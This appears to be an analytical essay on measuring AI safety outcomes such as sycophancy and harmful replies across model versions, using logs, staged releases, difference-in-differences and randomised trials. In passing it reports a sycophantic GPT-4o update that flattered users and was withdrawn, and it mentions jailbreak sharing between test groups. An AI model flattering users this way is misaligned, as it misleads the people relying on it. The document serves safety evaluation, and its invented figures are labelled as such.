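When only logs are available, it is safer to measure user pressure from the first message, because the model's replies can't have influenced it. A first message that gives a one-sided account and demands agreement is already likely to elicit sycophancy.

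### What a topic classifier reads

Sycophancy rates differ a lot between topics, which is a reason to control for topic. But topic is a baseline variable only if the classifier labels it using text that the model version couldn't have influenced.

Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, gives a language model the transcript of a conversation up to and including the latest reply or a randomly sampled one (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. For open-ended questions, Clio turns these short answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.

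The instructions for those answers include sample summaries. One describes a user asking how to make anthrax and ends by noting that the AI system refused. If one model version refuses a request and another answers the same request, the two conversations could therefore get different summaries and end up in different clusters. An analyst who controlled for cluster would then partly be controlling for refusal.

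Asking about the user doesn't prevent this. One of Clio's standard questions is about the user's overall request, but the language model still reads the replies, and the user's later messages may be reactions to them. Anthropic's 2025 study likewise used the whole transcript to label the topic and the type of conversation. The 2026 guidance study assigned each conversation that covered several domains to the most prominent one. A long reply could easily affect which domain was most prominent if the classifier read it. By contrast, the grader in OpenAI's safe-completion study classified the user's intent from the prompt alone.

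Suppose each version has 1,000 conversations that open with a relationship question and 1,000 that open with a health question. The new version often responds to relationship questions by asking about the user's own stress and sleep. In 400 of these conversations the discussion stays on stress and sleep, so a classifier that reads the whole transcript labels them as health.

| Sycophantic conversations | Old version | New version |
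|---|---|---|
| Opened with a relationship question | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Opened with a health question | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Labelled "relationships" from the whole transcript | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Labelled "health" from the whole transcript | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 70 of 1,400 (5%) |

The overall rate falls from 15% to 11%. Controlling for the topic of the first message correctly gives an effect of −4 points, but controlling for the whole-transcript label gives an effect of zero, because the conversations that the new version improved are now labeled with a topic that has a lower rate.

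Relabelling can also make a version look worse. If the new version were still sycophantic in 250 of the conversations that opened with relationships, but moved 400 of the non-sycophantic ones to health, the sycophancy rate under the relationships label would rise from 25% to 42%. Adjusting for the label using the old topic mix would then show an increase of 7.6 points, even though the overall rate stayed at 15%.

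A more accurate classifier wouldn't fix either error. The labels in the example are correct, since those 400 conversations did become discussions of health. Clio recovered the known topics of invented conversations with 94% accuracy, but this doesn't show whether a conversation would have had the same topic with another model version.

Relabelling on this scale may be unusual for broad topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of claude.ai conversations span several topics, and these are the conversations whose topic label a reply could most easily change. Labels for narrower categories probably change more easily. The 2025 study allowed several labels per conversation, and most conversations in every category except sexual roleplay also counted as personal advice. If a classifier could assign only one label,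 small differences in a reply could change which one it assigned.

The same appendix also notes that two runs of the tool on identical data will produce different clusters, and it recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. An analyst who clustered each version's log separately could mistake this randomness for a change in topics, so both versions' conversations should at least go through the same run.

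If a study also uses a classifier to select conversations, the classifier can affect the comparison before any adjustment. Suppose a new version responds to factual questions about divorce by discussing what the user should do. If the classifier for personal guidance takes these replies as input, it may include conversations it would have excluded with the old version. The two samples would then contain different kinds of requests, even if users had asked both versions the same things.

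Classifying only the first user message avoids these problems, unless the user has already adapted to the version in earlier conversations, as in the WildChat case. Some first messages contain too little information to identify the topic, so this control may leave more confounding than a whole-transcript label would. An analyst can measure how much a whole-transcript label depends on the version by sending the same first messages to both versions and labelling the resulting conversations. Any systematic difference in the labels must then come from the replies.

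## A staged release: when the user population both differs and responds

Like topic labels, the user population is a control that a release can change, by driving people away or attracting new ones. The population also drifts on its own, so it is both a confounder and a descendant of the version. If an operator launches a version in one region before the others, the analyst has a chance to separate the two kinds of change.

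### A release in one region

This example and its figures are invented. An operator launches a new version in one region and keeps the old one in another. Users who write role-play get 10 harmful replies per 1,000 from the old version and 8 from the new one. Everyone else gets 1 per 1,000 from either version, and all users get the same number of replies.

Role-play users start at 20% of the population in both regions. Their share drifts up to 24% in the region without the release, and it would have done the same in the other region if the new version had not been released there. Instead, their share in the release region falls to 12%, because many role-play users dislike the new version and leave.

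| | Region without the release | Region with the release |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play users, before | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful replies per 1,000, before | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Role-play users, after | 24% | 12% |
| Harmful replies per 1,000, after | 3.16 | 1.84 |

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the region with the release and subtracts the change in the region without it:

```
(1.84 − 2.80) − (3.16 − 2.80) = −1.32 per 1,000
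```

A plain before-and-after comparison would give −0.96, because it ignores the rise in harm that was coming anyway.

Now suppose the analyst holds the current population fixed, as in the WildChat adjustment. With 12% role-play users, the old version would give 2.08 harmful replies per 1,000 and the new one gives 1.84, so the estimate is −0.24. The two estimates differ by 1.08 entirely because users left. Without the release, the role-play share would have been 12 points higher, and each point adds 0.09 harmful replies per 1,000 under the old version.

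### The parallel-trends assumption

Difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, meaning that without the release, the harm rate would have changed by the same amount in both regions, even if it started at different levels. An analyst can check whether the two rates moved together in the months before the release. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but a later event, such as a competitor's launch, could still have affected only one region.

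The release must also not affect the comparison region. If some role-play users got the old version back by pretending to be in that region, its role-play share might reach 25% instead of 24%. The estimate would then be −1.41, because some of the harm that left the first region would be counted in the comparison region. If role-play users hear about the release in advance and leave early, the "before" rate will be too low and the estimate too small in magnitude.

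### Where the users went

Whether −1.32 is a safety gain depends on the question. It is the right figure for the release's effect on the operator's harm rate. To find out whether the new version behaves better with its remaining users, an analyst should use −0.24. Neither figure is enough to determine the release's effect on the world, because the people who left may be using something else.

Suppose the region would have had 11,000 users without the release, 2,640 of them role-play users, and each user gets 100 replies. The release drives away only role-play users, 1,500 of them, which lowers their share to 12%. Harmful replies on the service fall by 1,728, from 3,476 to 1,748. If the 1,500 stop using chatbots, harmful replies across all services also fall by 1,728. If they move to a competitor that gives them 10 harmful replies per 1,000, they get 1,500 harmful replies there, and the overall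 reduction is only 228. The release increases total harm if the competitor's rate is above about 11.5 per 1,000.

Their leaving also causes a loss that the harm rate doesn't measure. The old version would have given these people 150,000 replies, of which 148,500 were harmless.

### Controls that are also consequences

*Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* addresses populations that change during a study. Many difference-in-differences methods for data that sample different people in each period assume that the population stays the same. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023) illustrate the danger with research on how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger and richer than those who came online later, so the newcomers' arrival could explain part of the fall in average music spending.

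Sant'Anna and Xu's estimator allows the population to change and measures the effect among people in the treated group after the treatment. In the invented case, with role-play as the recorded characteristic, it would give −0.24. This would be the whole version effect if the role-play users had left for unrelated reasons, but it omits the effect of departures that the release caused. They also offer a test that compares estimates with and without the assumption of a stable population. The test can show that the changing population affects the estimate, but not why the population changed.

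In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) take up the harder case, where the treatment changes a variable that the comparison needs. They call a variable a bad control if the treatment affects it and it influences how the outcome would have changed without the treatment. Their main example is occupation in a study of job loss and earnings. Earnings grow at different rates in different occupations, but losing a job can push people into another occupation.

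Including a bad control directly produced −0.24. Doing so assumes that the 12% share of role-play users would have occurred without the release.

Economists usually drop such variables instead, as *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) advises, but Caetano and colleagues show that dropping them can also cause bias. Dropping the role-play share worked in the invented case only because both regions started at 20% and would have drifted equally. Suppose the share grows by a fifth everywhere, but the region without the release starts at 10%. Its share reaches 12%, and its harm rate rises from 1.90 to 2.08. That rise of 0.18 is half the rise the other region would have had without the release, so difference-in-differences gives −1.14 instead of −1.32.

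### Estimating the population that would have existed

Caetano and colleagues propose to control for the value the variable would have had without the treatment. For the release, this means comparing at a role-play share of 24%, which nobody observed in the released region, so the analyst has to estimate it. Suppose the operator released the version in some of many districts, each with its own role-play share.

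The simpler of their two approaches controls only for the share before the release. It compares a released district that started at 20% with unreleased districts that also started at 20%. This works if districts with the same starting share and other baseline controls would have drifted in the same way. It also works if, given the starting share, the later share doesn't affect the trend in harm, but that is implausible here because harm depends directly on who is using the chatbot now.

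The other approach adds variables that help predict the drift, such as how many competing role-play apps each district had before the release. It has three steps:

1. In the unreleased districts, estimate how the harm rate changes for given starting and final role-play shares.
2. In the same districts, estimate the final share from the starting share and the additional variables.
3. For each released district, use step 2 to predict the share without the release, use step 1 to turn it into a change in harm, and subtract that from the observed change.

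With the invented figures, step 2 predicts 24%, which step 1 converts to a rise of 0.36. The observed change was −0.96, so the estimate is again −1.32. Caetano and colleagues also give a version for machine-learning models. It corrects the predictions by weighting the untreated units.

Both approaches still assume parallel trends, now among districts with the same role-play shares, and both need comparable districts without the release. The second also needs the log to contain every variable that affects both where the operator released the version and how the role-play share would have drifted. Both rely on panel data, which follow the same units over time, and most of the method can't be used if each period has a fresh sample. A log without user identifiers could therefore support an analysis by district but not by user.

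The assumptions about the drift can't be tested directly. But an analyst can pretend the release happened a few months earlier than it did and estimate its "effect" on both harm and the role-play share. Both estimates should be close to zero. If they aren't, and no better controls are available, the release's real effect may not be recoverable from the data.

### What the job-loss data showed

Caetano and colleagues applied nine estimators to data on 3,231 American workers between 1992 and 2002, of whom 748 lost a job through a layoff or closure. They measured occupation by its typical wage. Job loss lowered workers' earnings by about 7%. It also moved them into occupations that paid 2.6% less on average, which confirmed that occupation was a bad control.

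According to the paper's introduction, the new methods give estimates roughly 30% smaller than traditional ones. The 30% gap holds only against two-way fixed-effects regressions, an older method with a separate constant for each worker and each year. Those regressions put the loss at almost 10% with or without occupation, and they have other known problems when effects differ between people. A more modern estimator came within 3–4% of the new one, or about a quarter of a percentage point in earnings, also with or without occupation.

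The handling of the bad control mattered much less in this application than the choice of regression. Controlling only for the earlier occupation, with machine learning, gave an effect 9% larger than the main estimate. The staged release differs because it halved the share of role-play users, a much larger change in the control than the slight drop in the occupation measure that job loss caused.

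Caetano and colleagues also warn against the common practice of running an analysis with and without a doubtful control and taking agreement between the estimates as reassurance. The warning is sound because both estimates can be biased in the same direction. In the job-loss data, the two estimates were closer to each other than to the preferred one, but the differences are so small that this is a weak example.

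### A real staged release

The petition site Change.org launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this gap for a difference-in-differences study of 1.5 million petitions. The tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from a baseline of 110. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, but the interval included zero (−6.4 to +1.3).

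The study faced the same threat, although its outcomes weren't about safety. An easier tool could have attracted less committed writers, whose petitions would have done worse anyway. Corpus and colleagues found that participation had stayed constant, and they got similar results for people who wrote petitions both before and after the launch. Neither check is complete alone, because a constant total can hide equal numbers of arrivals and departures, and repeat writers may be unusual.

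They also compared countries by whether the tool was available there, regardless of which writers used it, to avoid comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't. They left out a 26-week trial period before the full launch because they didn't know which users had the tool then. An operator that tests a safety update on part of a region should record who received it, or the data from the test period will be unusable too.

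### Users who choose their version

Outside a staged release, people often choose which version they use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, many users protested. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), some had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes paying customers who saw the choice of model as a right, including some who had built their work routines around GPT-4o.

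If the most attached users went back to GPT-4o, GPT-5's log would contain fewer signs of emotional reliance regardless of how GPT-5 replied. We can't tell from the protests how many did. A change in users could also have affected the results of the October 2025 update, which OpenAI credited with safer replies. OpenAI estimated that replies handling emotional reliance badly fell by about 80% relative to the version of August 15, but its post describes no random assignment of users. OpenAI also warns that its estimates of how common such conversations are may shift as users' behaviour changes.

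Following the same people across versions removes fixed differences between users. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a judge model rate the health conversations. Among 240 users who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the judge flagged 19.0% of the conversations with GPT-5 as high-risk and 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1.

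This is better evidence than the raw trend across models, but the GPT-5.1 conversations came later, and a person's health questions may become more serious over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when the conversation took place. They report that the trend across models remains after they adjust for the type of health question. However, their classifier reads the model's replies as well as the user's messages, so the question type it assigns may depend on the model version. They also recruited people who were still using ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026, so their sample leaves out anyone who had already quit because of a new version.

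### Measuring the population before the release

An operator could avoid some of these problems by labelling each user based on conversations from before the release. But the analyst must keep every labelled user in the comparison, including those who later leave. Excluding the users who leave would cause the same kind of bias as comparing only conversations that continue after a refusal.

*Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues, 2024) shows that difference-in-differences among people observed in both periods generally fails to estimate a meaningful effect if staying is related to the outcome. It instead estimates a range for the effect among people who would have stayed under either version.

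For example, suppose each region starts with 1,000 labelled users. After the release, 900 are still active in the region with the old version and 800 in the region with the new one. If nobody who would leave under the old version would stay under the new one, and the new version would have left 800 active in the other region too, then 100 of the 900 stayed only because they kept the old version, but we can't tell from the log which 100.

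Suppose that among the 900, 100 people got one more harmful reply than before, 50 got one fewer, and the rest saw no change, while the average among the 800 stayed the same. In a direct comparison, the release then appears to have prevented 56 harmful replies per 1,000 users. But if the 100 people to exclude are those who got more harmful replies, the release caused 63 more per 1,000. If they are the 50 who got fewer and 50 who saw no change, it prevented 125 per 1,000. Assuming parallel trends among people who would have stayed anyway, the effect on them could lie anywhere between these two extremes.

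Users who join after the release also have no pre-release labels, and they may cause much of the drift, as they did in the Bing Copilot data. A study of existing users therefore estimates a narrower effect than the district-level approach.

### Assigning versions to users at random

Random assignment by user removes the need to assume parallel trends. The two groups start with the same mix of people apart from chance, and any later difference in who remains is an effect of the version. The analyst should count each user in the group the operator assigned them to, a rule called intention to treat.

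If the operator in the invented case assigned 11,000 users to each version, the old version would produce 316 harmful replies per 1,000 assigned users and the new one 159. Dividing the new version's harmful replies by only the 9,500 users who stay gives 184 per 1,000, which understates the reduction on the service. The rate per assigned user counts people who left as receiving no harmful replies, but they may receive them elsewhere, so the operator would need to ask a sample of them where they went before claiming that the harm had disappeared.

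Randomisation has limits too. It measures how a version affects people who already use the service, while a regional launch also captures changes in who signs up. Users may share jailbreaks between the groups, and someone assigned to the stricter version could open a second account to get the other.

Operators often test prompts on random groups of users, but Kireyev explains why they seldom test refusal policies this way. One group would have to receive answers to risky requests that the policy would normally refuse, which is ethically hard to justify. Outsiders can't run such a test, and nobody can run one on a model that is no longer in service. When randomised tests are possible, Kireyev still prefers them for estimating effects on a whole population.

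The test also has to measure the right outcome. Before its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the test tracked ratings, preferences and usage, but had no adequate measure of sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* reproduces a news report in which four employees said users in the test were more likely to return each day. If so, the sycophantic version also brought people back more often, and a harm rate per reply would have missed the additional exposure.

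OpenAI altered the system prompt the night before the withdrawal, so the logs from those days mix two changes. The withdrawal is therefore not a clean second experiment, even though the old version returned within days and the user population had little time to change.

Academic trials come closer to measuring harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports two large trials that randomly assigned people to variants of a model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The researchers adjusted this tendency inside the model, so the variants differed far less than two commercial releases would. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those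 with an AI completed twelve sessions over three weeks. Such a schedule helps measure how a given amount of use affects people, but it can't show how many would have stopped using the challenging AI on their own.

Trials also differ in how they treat people who drop out. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) kept all participants in the analysis of a wellbeing app, however little they used it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) analysed only the 155 of 183 participants who finished. Only slightly more of the dropouts came from the control group, so the bias may be small, but the people who left each group may still have differed. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) checked its results by weighting the remaining participants to account for unequal dropout, which works only if the recorded variables explain who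 left.

The survey study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) had 439 participants, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots by the second round. It recorded their later use as zero, then repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions. Zero was correct because these people no longer used chatbots, but it would be a poor guess for the harm experienced by someone who had only changed provider.

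### How wrong the assumptions could be

An operator that has already released a version in one region can't go back and randomise, but it can calculate how much the answer depends on the assumed drift. In the invented case, if the role-play share would have been s percent without the release, the effect per 1,000 replies is:

```
effect = 1.84 − (1 + 0.09 × s)
```

The effect is −1.32 at a share of 24%, −0.96 at 20%, and −1.86 at 30%. It is zero only if the share would have fallen to about 9% on its own. An analyst who has seen the share stay between 18% and 25% for two years could be fairly confident that the release lowered the operator's harm rate, but much less confident about the size of the reduction. That range doesn't show how harm changed elsewhere, which depends on where the 1,500 people went and what the chatbots there replied.
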